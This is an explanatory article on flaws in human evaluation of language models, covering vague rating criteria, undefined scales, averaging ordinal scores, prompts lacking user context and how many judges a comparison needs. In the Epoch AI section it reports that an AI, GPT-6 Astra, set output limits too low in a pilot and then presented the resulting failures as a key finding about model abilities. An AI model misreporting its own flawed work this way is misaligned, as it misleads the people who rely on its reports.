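# Weaknesses in the human evaluation of language models: vague questions, few judges and missing details

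## How human judgments become a score

In language model research, human evaluation means asking people to read a model's output and judge how good it is. Researchers use the results to compare models, to decide whether a change in training helped, and to check whether a cheaper automatic measure is reliable. Papers call these people annotators, raters, evaluators or judges. An item is whatever a judge responds to, whether a single output or a pair to compare. Both the practice and criticism of it predate chatbots, having developed in machine translation, summarisation and other branches of natural language generation (the production of text by computer). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys two decades of criticism of how researchers evaluate generated text, both with human judges and with automatic metrics.

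In a hypothetical evaluation with a typical setup, a team wants to know which of two models, A and B, gives better answers. It collects 100 prompts and has both models answer each one. Three judges then rate all 200 answers from 1 to 5 in response to "How good is this answer?" Model A averages 3.9, model B averages 3.7, and the team reports that A is better.

### From the question to the claim

Gehrmann and colleagues describe evaluation as a pipeline of many steps, with mistakes along the way "funneled" into the final numbers. In the example, the first step is to choose a quality criterion, the property that the judges will assess. The team never really made that choice, because "good" could mean accurate, useful, readable or tactful. If A writes more pleasantly while B gets more facts right, either model could deserve the higher mark. Ratings may also be the wrong instrument. Gehrmann and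 colleagues distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which assesses a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people doing a task. If the team wants to know whether the answers help customers fix their printers, it could count the printers that get fixed.

A team with a clear criterion still has to put it into words, because judges know only the question and the guidelines, which are the written instructions, definitions and examples the team supplies. If the question is "How good is this answer?", one judge may score correctness, another completeness, and a third may deduct a point for wordiness. The average score then mixes these properties in unknown proportions.

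The 100 prompts represent everything that users might ask. If the team took them from a collection of trivia questions, the result may not carry over to requests for legal advice or help with a spreadsheet. The three judges also represent a larger group, and the result depends heavily on where the team found them. Members of the team may recognise their own model's style. Strangers hired online may lack the knowledge to spot an error, and specialists may care about faults that ordinary users would not notice.

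Once rating begins, working conditions can affect the scores. A judge who always sees A's answer before B's may judge B's by comparison with A's. A judge's standards can drift between the tenth answer and the two-hundredth. A judge paid per answer has a reason to skim.

Before the analysis, the team may discard ratings from a judge who rushed or misunderstood the task. This can remove bad data, but it can also determine the result. Suppose three judges gave model A averages of 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6, and model B averages of 3.6, 3.8 and 3.7. These produce the published scores of 3.9 for A and 3.7 for B. Without the first judge, both models average 3.75. If the team chose its exclusion rule after seeing the ratings, an outsider can't tell whether it was removing bad data or selecting the result it wanted.

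Averaging removes more information. Each model received 300 ratings, so a gap of 0.2 means that A collected 60 more points in total (0.2 × 300). Very different ratings can produce this gap. A may have scored one point higher in 60 of the 300 pairs of ratings and tied in the rest. Or B may have refused to answer five prompts, and all three judges gave it 1 and gave A 5 each time (5 × 3 × 4 = 60). The models would then be level on the other 95 prompts, and the refusals would account for the whole gap. The average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the judges may not have used the scale that way.

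The team observed that three people marked A's 100 answers 0.2 higher on average than the other model's 100. Concluding that "A is better" assumes that the difference would hold for other prompts and judges, and that the marks reflect quality. A standard error, which estimates how far an average would move by chance with a different sample, helps to assess the first assumption but not the second. A model can also be better than another without being good. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that current evaluation techniques concentrate on selecting the best model, whereas finding serious faults requires describing how good that model is.

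An evaluation's protocol is everything that determines how it is run, including the items, judges, interface, exclusions and analysis. In *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) propose classifying evaluations separately by which aspect of quality they assess and how they assess it. Two papers may both report a "human evaluation of quality" but differ in both. Belz and colleagues point out that readers generally cannot tell which published evaluations should give similar results on the same outputs.

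### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well a score measures what its users take it to measure. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes both ideas from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have to ask whether a pupil would get a similar mark next week and whether the mark reflects ability in the subject.

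A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the 100 prompts are questions about drug doses and the three judges have no medical training. They cannot check a dose, so they reward a clear layout and a confident tone, and Model A has more of both. Two new panels of three judges with the same background also give 3.9 and 3.7, so the score is reliable. A pharmacist then reads the answers and finds more wrong doses in A's than in B's. The score is therefore not a valid measure of correctness, although it may be a very good measure of how confident an answer sounds. Adding a hundred more judges of the same kind would make the score more precise without making it a better measure of correctness.

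Poor reliability undermines a result even when the question is well worded. If a second panel put B ahead by 0.2 and a third found no difference, the original result could not show which model had more of any property.

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers assess systems that help users reach a goal through conversation, describes a frequent trade-off between reliability and validity. Human ratings are more valid than automatic metrics because they are closer to people's experience of a system, but they are also more subjective and so less reliable. This is a reasonable account of human ratings in general, but a particular set of ratings can still lack validity, as the panel that marked drug doses shows.

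### Direct and relative rating

The judges in the example gave direct ratings, marking each answer on its own. The team could instead have shown the judges both answers to a prompt, in random order, and asked which was better. This method, called relative rating, produces a raw count of wins, losses and ties.

Direct rating shows how good each answer is as well as which is better, provided that the judges share some idea of what a 4 means. Relative rating does not need that shared idea, because judges compare the answers with each other, but it produces a winner even when both answers are dreadful. Research on which form works better has given mixed results. As Gehrmann and colleagues recount, Belz and Kow argued in 2010 that judges find rating scales unintuitive and agree poorly when using them, and that asking for preferences eases these problems to some extent. Bojar and colleagues (2016)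 and Novikova and colleagues (2018) later found that direct and relative ratings ranked systems in much the same order.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of judgment on the same work. Its benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and data visualisations, each with a finished version by a human professional. For the main score, three judges independently compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept it, a reasonable client would accept it as matching the professional's, or it is acceptable and better than the professional's. This resembles direct rating because each agent is rated separately, but the judges have a fixed human reference and a written definition of each verdict. The majority verdict counts, and an agent's automation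 rate is the share of projects on which that verdict is one of the two accepting ones.

For the relative score, judges see work from two agents and say which is closer to an acceptable job and which has the higher overall quality. If either agent failed the job, the judgment about completion decides the comparison; if both succeeded, the judgment about quality does. The researchers then convert wins into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. With ratings R for the two agents, the probability that A beats B is

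P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

In the first results, from October 2025, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 0.8%, a difference of about four projects. Their Elo ratings were 509 and 411, on a scale that sets the human professionals at 1,000. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Manus would be expected to win about 64 of 100 comparisons with Gemini. The two scores also ranked the agents differently, with ChatGPT agent fifth by automation rate and third by Elo. Relative ratings could show progress on projects that every agent had failed, but on their own, without the human reference point, they would not have shown that nearly all the work was unacceptable.

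### Why people still do the judging

Some tasks don't need human judges because a program can check a sum and software tests can check much code. Other tasks, such as writing a summary or designing a logo, have no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person, but Gehrmann and colleagues note that such comparisons become less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that automated metrics work poorly on long-form text and that the field still regards human evaluation as the gold standard there. Researchers increasingly prompt language models to rate outputs in place of people, but they still need human ratings to find out how well these automated judges perform.

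Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They settled on human judges, who took 11.4 minutes on average to compare a piece of work with the human reference and reach a verdict. Judging probably gets harder as the work improves. Judges can easily reject a corrupted file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, but with competent work they must decide what a reasonable client would accept.

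The research group Epoch AI also grades by hand. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, including graphic design and research planning, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one case, a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge who did not examine the set-up could miss this flaw. In a further round that November, none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

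### The "gold standard" inference

A team concludes that model A is better than model B because people rated A higher and the team treats human ratings as the gold standard.

In medicine, a "gold standard" is usually the best available test for a condition, and doctors know that it is sometimes wrong. The premise that human rating is the gold standard for open-ended text is plausible in that sense. But the conclusion also requires that this particular use of human rating, with this question and these three judges, gave the right result. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that researchers often go further and treat human evaluation as "a panacea that reveals the ultimate truth" about a system.

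To reach its conclusion, the team has to assume that the question picked out a definite property, that the judges all understood the question in the same way, and that "better" in the published claim refers only to that property. It also has to assume that the judges could detect the property in answers of this kind and looked for it. Finally, there must have been enough judges and prompts that another panel with different prompts would also favour A. The panel that marked drug doses would meet this last condition and still lead the team to the wrong conclusion about correctness.

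When a paper leaves out how its evaluation was run, readers lose their grounds for believing that one model is better than another, even if the conclusion is true. They cannot tell whether the judges were pharmacists or passers-by, or whether an exclusion rule was fixed in advance or chosen afterwards to suit the results. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper can report, including the guidelines, the number of judges and the handling of disagreements. Not all of them apply to every study, and the researchers expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

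Researchers who reuse the ratings for other purposes also inherit these assumptions. If the team adopts an automated judge because its marks on drug doses closely match the panel's, the judge may be fast and consistent at detecting confident prose rather than correct doses.

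## What the judges are asked

If researchers ask "How good is this answer?", each judge has to decide what the question means. An evaluation can be vague in four ways. First, researchers may name a criterion without defining it. If they ask for a rating of "fluency", one judge may look for grammatical mistakes and another for sentences that sound natural. Second, they may not define the points on a scale, so one judge gives an answer with one slip a 4 and another gives it a 3. Third, they may ask about several properties at once. If they ask "Is the answer clear and accurate?", a judge who finds it clear but wrong has no right reply to give. Fourth, the user's prompt may leave out what a good answer depends on. A judge can't say which reply to "Which laptop should I buy?" is better without knowing the buyer's budget and what the laptop is for.

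### Names without definitions

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, made the first broad count of undefined criteria. They went through 578 papers from the main conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. Most of those 165 assessed more than one criterion, which gave 478 evaluations under 204 different names. The researchers then used all the information in each paper to work out what the judges had really assessed, and grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, which left 71 distinct criteria.

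The papers did not define the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%) and omitted the question judges were asked for 311 (65%). For 98, they did not name the criterion. Readers can't infer the missing definitions from the criteria's names, because researchers used the same name for different things. Howcroft and colleagues sorted the uses of "fluency" into 15 groups. Some teams asked about grammar, some about readability, some about whether a human might have written the text, and others about two or three such properties together. Among other common criteria, "readability" covered ten meanings, "coherence" eight and "clarity" four.

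To make these counts, the researchers often had to infer what the judges were asked to assess. In a trial on ten other papers, nine of the researchers labelled the criteria separately and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, on a scale where chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The five who agreed best reached 0.25. Part of the disagreement was technical, since one person might list three criteria where another listed one, and the researchers improved their instructions before the final count. Another group might still have counted 60 criteria, or 90. But the low agreement also supports the complaint, because even after close reading, specialists often disagreed about what the judges had assessed.

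In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) offer a common vocabulary called QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy). They took the 478 evaluations from the earlier survey, added 455 from recent papers across language processing, and derived 114 standard criteria. They identify each criterion by what the evaluation treats as a better system, regardless of the name it uses. For example, a 2002 study timed eight people who booked flights by talking to a computer, and a 2009 study timed 200 people who used two search algorithms. Both measure task completion speed, because in both a better system is one that lets people finish sooner.

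The QCET taxonomy sorts criteria by what a judge has to look at. A judge can assess grammar from the output alone, but needs the input as well to check whether a paraphrase preserves its meaning. Other criteria require a model answer for comparison, or something outside the system, such as a user carrying out a task. The taxonomy also separates three types of quality. Correctness concerns errors that a judge can count, so a perfect output has none. No list of errors fully defines goodness, because a text without mistakes may still not sound human. A feature is a property, such as complexity, that is desirable in some texts and a fault in others. A criterion may also concern the form of an output, its content, or both.

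In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) apply their taxonomy to a 2018 evaluation of "naturalness" by Novikova and colleagues. The judges were asked whether a native speaker could have produced the utterance, which is a question about native-speaker likeness. Naturalness also depends on the situation. A native speaker could easily ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be unnatural halfway through explaining a recipe. When the name and the question conflict, Belz and colleagues classify the evaluation by the question, because that is what the judges answered.

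However, a judge cannot tell from a standard name how to rate a text. QCET defines a system as better in fluency if it produces more fluent output. Belz and colleagues chose this wording to keep the names of other criteria out of each definition, and it helps researchers see whether two evaluations had the same aim. But it does not help two judges who disagree about whether a long sentence is fluent. They need examples and rules, which each evaluation team has to write for its own task.

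Researchers still haven't agreed on common names for their criteria. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract details of evaluations from conference papers of 2020 to 2025, and analysed 3,334 papers on open-ended generation. They had to add six criteria to QCET to cover what they found. In dialogue research, fluency and informativeness became much rarer as criteria for human judges, probably because modern models do well on both. The criteria most characteristic of dialogue papers are now engagingness and appropriateness, which are no easier to apply without a definition. Yang and colleagues classified each criterion from its name alone, which can produce errors, as the case of "naturalness" shows. Their counts are therefore good evidence of the words researchers use, but weaker evidence of what judges assessed.

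### Guidelines and the points of a scale

A paper's judges may have had better definitions than its readers, because their guidelines may have included details that the paper left out. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, examined 227 sets of guidelines from papers at three large conferences between 2020 and 2022. Most papers with human evaluations in that period published no guidelines. Two trained students checked each set for defects, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one defect in 77% of the sets.

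Ruan and colleagues wrote a faulty set of guidelines for judging summaries of film reviews, to illustrate the types of defect. Judges first see a summary labelled as human-written and then three by machines, which encourages them to favour the human one. They have to rank the four summaries for "relevance", "consistency", "fluency" and "coherence", but the guidelines do not define these words or allow ties. It is unclear whether judges should compare the machine summaries with the original reviews or with the human summary. Judges must also use unexplained specialist software and score coherence one sentence at a time, although coherence depends on how sentences fit together. The guidelines do not mention whether the reviewers consented to the use of their reviews.

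In the real guidelines, the most common defects were ambiguous task definitions and unclear rating criteria. One team asked judges to choose the better of two image captions, defined "better" as more "descriptive and/or figurative", and otherwise left the choice to subjective judgement. Judges could therefore prefer either a plain, accurate caption or a striking metaphor. The 77% figure does not show how much each fault changed the scores, because Ruan and colleagues counted faults in the wording and did not rerun the evaluations with repaired guidelines. A missing privacy statement, for instance, may not change the scores at all.

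They also tried to detect the defects automatically. In their best method, they gave TEXT-DAVINCI-003 a description of each defect and some worked examples, and had it reason before answering. This method achieved a macro-F1 of 0.54 on the real guidelines. Macro-F1 penalises both missed defects and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1. Each check cost about two cents. The models in this test are now several generations old, so the score is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

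When a scale is undefined, judges can give different scores even if they agree about an answer's quality. Suppose an answer is correct but omits a useful step. One judge reserves 5 for work that an expert would be proud of and gives the answer 3, while another starts from 5, deducts a point for the omission and gives it 4. If both judges rate both models, a constant difference in strictness cancels out when the team compares the averages. If one judge rates model A and the other rates B, that difference affects the gap between the averages and could easily exceed the team's gap of 0.2. Even when every judge rates everything, one who uses the whole scale has more influence on the gap than one who gives only 3s and 4s.

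A team can reduce the problem by describing each point on the scale as something a judge can recognise, such as "correct, but leaves out a step the user needs". The Remote Labor Index did this for its three verdicts. Adding more numbers to the scale does not have the same effect. In one set of guidelines that Ruan and colleagues classed as defective, judges gave a text a single score from 0 to 100 for both similarity of meaning and grammar. They deducted 30 points for a sentence with a different meaning and 25 for an incomplete sentence. A text that misled the reader could therefore score 70, only five points below one that merely looked careless.

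### Averaging the ratings

Even well-described points on a rating scale are only ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. Most psychologists learn this distinction from S. S. Stevens's levels of measurement, as Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*. By Stevens's rules, an average makes sense only for interval data, but few researchers follow this rule. In *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, Sönning (2024) reviewed 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals and found that the vast majority of researchers with ordinal ratings turned them into numbers, almost always with equal spacing.

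According to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), averaging ratings assumes that judges see every step on the rating scale as the same size, which nobody can verify. If they don't, the system with the higher average may be the one they value less. Suppose a company has two models draft replies to customers. Model A gets a 4 for all 100 drafts, an average of 4.0. Model B gets a 5 for 60 drafts and a 2 for the other 40, an average of 3.8. If staff can send a draft rated 5 unchanged but have to rewrite anything lower, they can send 60 of B's drafts and none of A's.

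A little algebra shows when this can happen. Let s1 to s5 be the true values of the five points, and let P(≥k) be the share of a model's ratings at point k or above. The average value of its outputs is then

s1 + (s2 − s1)·P(≥2) + (s3 − s2)·P(≥3) + (s4 − s3)·P(≥4) + (s5 − s4)·P(≥5).

Ordinary averaging sets every step in brackets to 1. If one model has the larger share at every threshold, it scores higher whatever the step sizes. In the example, A leads at the thresholds of 3 and 4 (100% against 60%) and B leads at 5 (60% against 0%), so the winner depends on the step sizes.

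Defenders of averaging argue that it usually ranks systems in the right order, even if the points on the rating scale aren't equally spaced. Direct and relative ratings produce similar rankings, which supports this argument because relative ratings don't assume equal spacing. A clearly better model will also often have a larger share of ratings above any cutoff on the scale, which gives it a higher average however the points are spaced. The argument is weakest when two models are close, or when one is dependable and the other is sometimes excellent and sometimes useless. Readers can check the ranking if the paper reports how many ratings each model received at each point.

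Averaging ratings may also hide a real difference between systems. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) compared averaging with ordinal mixed-effects models, which estimate the boundaries between points on the rating scale from the data and allow for variation between judges and items. In simulations, these models were better at detecting small differences between systems, especially when the ratings varied widely. A team's gain from using them would depend on how closely its ratings resemble the simulated ones.

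### Several properties in one score

Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that mentioned between two and four criteria, such as fluency and grammaticality. Judges can agree on how well a text meets each criterion and still give it different scores if they weigh the criteria differently. "How good is this answer?" is the extreme case, since the judge chooses both the criteria and their weights.

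Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured what goes into an overall score of this kind. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by language models and some by people. One group of online workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Another group answered yes or no to questions about ten types of error, such as whether the text contained a false statement, strayed from the topic or refused a reasonable request. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much lower the overall score was when each type of error was present.

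Refusals lowered the mark most. False statements and misreported information from the request lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so an effect would have been hard to detect. False statements may have had little effect because the people who gave the marks noticed them but didn't mind much, or because they never noticed them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, since different people identified the errors.

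Asking about each property separately did not make the judges' answers fully independent. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed judges a text that a model had written for a different request. Judges rated it lower than the text beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more false statements and self-contradictions in these texts, although neither kind of error depends on the request. The researchers suspect that judges form a general impression first and then find errors that fit it.

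Tone also affected judgments of fact. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously or with authority. They then checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves and compared their findings with the online workers'. The workers missed many factual errors, especially when the text sounded confident. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, because the researchers also designed the experiment. The models date from 2023, and their errors were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

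The workers rewarded a confident tone, as the panel that marked drug doses did. They had a clear yes-or-no question about facts, so the wording was not the main problem.

### Prompts that leave out the user's needs

Clear criteria do not help much if the judges don't know what the user wanted. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to compare models. GPT-4o classed 18% as lacking essential information ("What is the best team in the league?"), 19% as matters of opinion and 76% as open to many detailed answers, with some prompts in more than one class. The 76% figure overstates the problem, because an open-ended prompt is not necessarily a bad one. In a stricter test, all three language models used classed 1,881 prompts, just over half, as needing more context.

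The researchers then had language models write the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include that the user has high blood pressure. They compared giving the context to no one, to the judges only, and to both the judges and the models. For each of these three arrangements and each of three pairs of models, three people judged the responses to 100 prompts, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

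Judges agreed somewhat more when they had context. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority, which would be 67% if every vote split two to one. Agreement was between 66% and 71% for the three pairs of models without context, and between 74% and 76% when both judges and models had it. Only the rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B, from 66% to 75%, was statistically significant. Context may not explain the whole increase, because judges who had it also checked each response against every listed need before choosing a winner, while the others chose straight away.

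The winner changed as well. With no context, judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash on 49% of prompts and GPT-4o on 40%. When both judges and models had context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. But when only the judges had context, Gemini stayed ahead by 51% to 41%. This suggests that GPT-4o won because its new responses were better adapted to the user's needs, not because judges had misread the original responses. Gemma 2 27B likewise overtook Jamba 1.5 Large only when the models had context. Gemini's lead without context was 40 prompts to 33, a gap that chance could easily produce.

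So an evaluation that uses prompts without context compares the models' default answers, and a team that has information about its product's users may pick the wrong model on that basis. Judges can compare surface qualities such as layout without knowing what the user needs. When they were given context, the share of their explanations that appealed to style, length or similar qualities fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, according to Malaviya and colleagues.

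### Turning "good" into questions that judges can answer

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, put unusual effort into a single criterion: whether a source document supports what a model has written. They replaced a general rating of accuracy with two yes-or-no questions. A judge first decides whether all of the output is understandable without seeing the source, since judges who can see it tend to use it to fill in whatever the output leaves unclear. If the answer is yes, the judge sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the output.

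Judges put "according to the source" in front of the statement and ask whether the resulting sentence is true. Suppose the source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. A judge can then accept the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because his age follows from those dates. If the output changes even a small detail or omits important context, the judge should answer no. Judges can also flag an item that is too garbled to assess.

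The researchers first tested their instructions in a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which the judges wrote down a reason for every rating. They used these reasons to find and revise instructions that the judges had misunderstood, then checked some of the next ratings for remaining errors. The judges, nine full-time staff trained by the researchers, kept a record of cases they found hard. The researchers ruled on these cases and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. Writing reasons slowed the judges, who spent an average of 375 seconds on a conversational answer in the pilot and 73 seconds by the end of the main study, when they no longer had to explain their ratings.

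On the question about support, the judges' agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four datasets. They agreed less on whether a text was understandable, with an alpha of 0.46 on news summaries. In a comparison on 50 summaries, their agreement with two of the researchers on this question was no better than chance. One summary mentioned a lecturer who "shares his expert advice" and then claimed that anyone could improve their tasting skills in four hours. The judges found this understandable, but the researchers did not. Even after a pilot and several revisions, the guidelines left unclear how much a reader should be willing to guess.

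The team with models A and B could do the same with its own question. Suppose its 100 prompts come from people with broken printers, and one prompt reads "My printer has disappeared from the list. What should I do?" The team would first add the printer model, the type of computer and how the two connect, and give these details to both the language models and the judges. It could then replace "How good is this answer?" with the questions below.

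| What the judge sees | Question | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Can you tell what the user should do at each step? | Yes / no |
| The answer and the printer's manual | Does the manual support every instruction? | Yes / no / not covered |
| The answer and the user's details | Does every step apply to this printer and this computer? | Yes / no |
| The answer, the manual and the user's details | Is a step missing that this user needs? | Yes / no |
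| Both models' answers and the user's details | Which answer would you rather receive, and why? | A / B / no preference |

A pilot would expose gaps in these questions. For example, an answer might suggest restarting the router, which the manual never mentions. If one judge replies "no" to the question about the manual and another replies "not covered", the team has to make a rule. It might decide that "no" is only for instructions that the manual contradicts, add the router example to the guidelines, and test the revised guidelines on 50 new answers. The team should finish revising before the main study so that every answer is judged by the same rules.

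The results might show that the manual supports every instruction in 70 of A's answers and 85 of B's, while judges would rather receive A's answer on 60 of the 100 prompts. The same answers could have produced the original averages of 3.9 and 3.7, which would not have shown that people preferred the model whose instructions were more often wrong.

### Whether precise questions measure too little

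Critics argue that tight definitions produce agreement by leaving out most of what users care about. Some of the best evidence for this comes from work on attribution. When Rashkin and colleagues compared news summaries, a system that copied sentences from the article scored 99% for attribution, one that wrote its own sentences scored 87%, and the news sites' own journalists scored 54%. In conversations based on single sentences from Wikipedia, replies by people scored 16%, against 92% for a model trained to keep to the source. A team that chose its model by this score alone would end up with one that copies. Rashkin and colleagues treat attribution as one measure among several, and point out that it does not establish truth, because the source itself may be wrong.

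Some qualities, such as humanlikeness, may not have a precise definition, so the table above keeps a question about preference. The Remote Labor Index dropped its checklists for a similar reason.

But the experiments by Hosking and colleagues give reason to doubt the critics' assumption that the vague question captures what the precise ones leave out. False statements had little effect on overall marks, and judges overlooked more of them in confident prose. Someone with a broken printer cares whether the instructions are right, but can't tell by reading them. An overall rating is also narrow, because it covers only what a judge notices on one reading.

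Researchers still disagree about how much an overall preference adds once judges have answered precise questions. When Malaviya and colleagues gave context to both judges and models, ties between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4% to 20% of prompts. The judges may have been too busy checking a list of needs to notice real differences in quality. Or both models may have met the user's needs, and the earlier preferences may have reflected little more than style. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. A team with a printer support assistant, for example, could find out for its own product by following up with customers and checking whether the preferences or the precise answers better predict which printers start working again.

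## How many judges and how many texts a comparison needs

Even with better questions, the team wouldn't know how far to trust a difference of 0.2, because its three judges and its 100 prompts are both samples. Researchers in educational testing often treat both explicitly as samples. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, treats the writing tasks and the markers as samples from larger "universes". But Homan, Korn and colleagues point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that nearly all significance tests in AI evaluation account only for the choice of inputs.

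### Error from judges and error from prompts

Suppose that K judges all rate both models' answers to N prompts. For each prompt, the team subtracts a judge's mark for B from the same judge's mark for A. If the judges and prompts are random samples, the average of these differences has a variance (the square of its standard error) of

s_J²/K + s_I²/N + s_E²/(NK).

The judge term, s_J²/K, reflects the choice of judges. Some judges like A's manner more than others do, and s_J is the standard deviation across judges of their average preference for A over B. A judge's overall strictness does not add to s_J, since the same judge rates both models. The prompt term, s_I²/N, reflects the choice of prompts. A may be far better than B at explaining recipes but worse at drafting complaints, and s_I measures how much the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt. The remaining term, with standard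 deviation s_E, covers everything else, such as a judge's dislike of one particular answer or a lapse of attention.

Suppose the team knows from larger studies that s_J is 0.25, s_I is 0.8 and s_E is 1.0 on its five-point scale. With three judges and 100 prompts, the variance is 0.0625/3 + 0.64/100 + 1/300, or about 0.031, and the standard error is 0.175. The judge term makes up about two thirds of that variance.

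The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were really equal. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The difference then has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.34. The team's difference of 0.2 is well below that, so it is not statistically significant.

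The team could easily have reached the opposite conclusion by averaging the three marks for each answer and then running a test across the 100 prompts, which leaves out the judge term. The standard error would have been 0.099, and a difference of 0.2 would have counted as significant at 2.03 standard errors. But that calculation tests only whether the same three judges would still prefer A on another 100 prompts. It would be enough if those judges were the model's only users, but the claim that "A is better" also covers people who were not on the panel.

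Adding prompts does little to solve this problem. If the same three judges rated 1,000 prompts, the team would collect ten times as many ratings but reduce the standard error only to 0.148. Twelve judges rating the original 100 prompts would reduce it to 0.112 with four times as many ratings, though a difference of 0.2 would still be only 1.8 standard errors. With three judges, the standard error can't fall below 0.144 however many prompts they rate. The limit for 100 prompts is 0.080, even with an unlimited number of judges.

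### Estimating how much judges differ

In practice the team would probably have to estimate s_J from its own panel. Its three judges preferred A by 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36. An estimate from only three judges is imprecise. If judges' preferences follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.19 to about 2.3. A t-test on the judges' three averages allows for this uncertainty, but it requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96.

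A low estimate from a small panel is no safer. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters scored each attribute of model-written code. The researchers estimated the variance between raters at 0.0014, against 2.8027 for the remaining error, and concluded that the raters were highly consistent. With so few raters, the true variance could be many times larger. The estimate also doesn't measure s_J, because the researchers' statistical model allowed some raters to be stricter than others overall but didn't allow raters to differ in how much they favoured a particular language model.

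A team can take an estimate from a larger study with similar judges and texts, or run a pilot with more judges than it plans to use later. *ImagenHub* (2023), a benchmark for image generators, ran a pilot in which ten people rated 15 images. The average score stayed near 0.70 no matter how many raters it included, so it settled on three for efficiency. But all 15 images came from one model. Judges can give a model a stable average and still disagree about whether it is better than another, so a pilot for a comparison needs outputs from both models.

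### Statistical power

Before collecting ratings, a team can calculate how likely its design is to detect a real difference of a given size. This probability is called statistical power, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer one to the other. Researchers who ask 100 people have a better than 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but the chance falls to about 30% if they ask only 25.

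The table below gives the power of several designs if model A is really better by 0.2, with the same values of s_J, s_I and s_E as before. A pair of ratings is one judge's marks for both answers to a prompt.

| Judges | Prompts | Pairs of ratings | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.175 | 21% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.148 | 27% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.112 | 43% |
| 12 | 250 | 3,000 | 0.090 | 60% |
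| 25 | 260 | 6,500 | 0.072 | 80% |

These figures assume that the team knows s_J. If it has to estimate s_J from the panel, power is lower, especially with three judges.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With three judges and 100 prompts, only a difference of 0.34 or more is significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in A's favour overstates it by at least 70%. Card and colleagues warn that such exaggerations can distort a whole literature if researchers publish only their significant findings.

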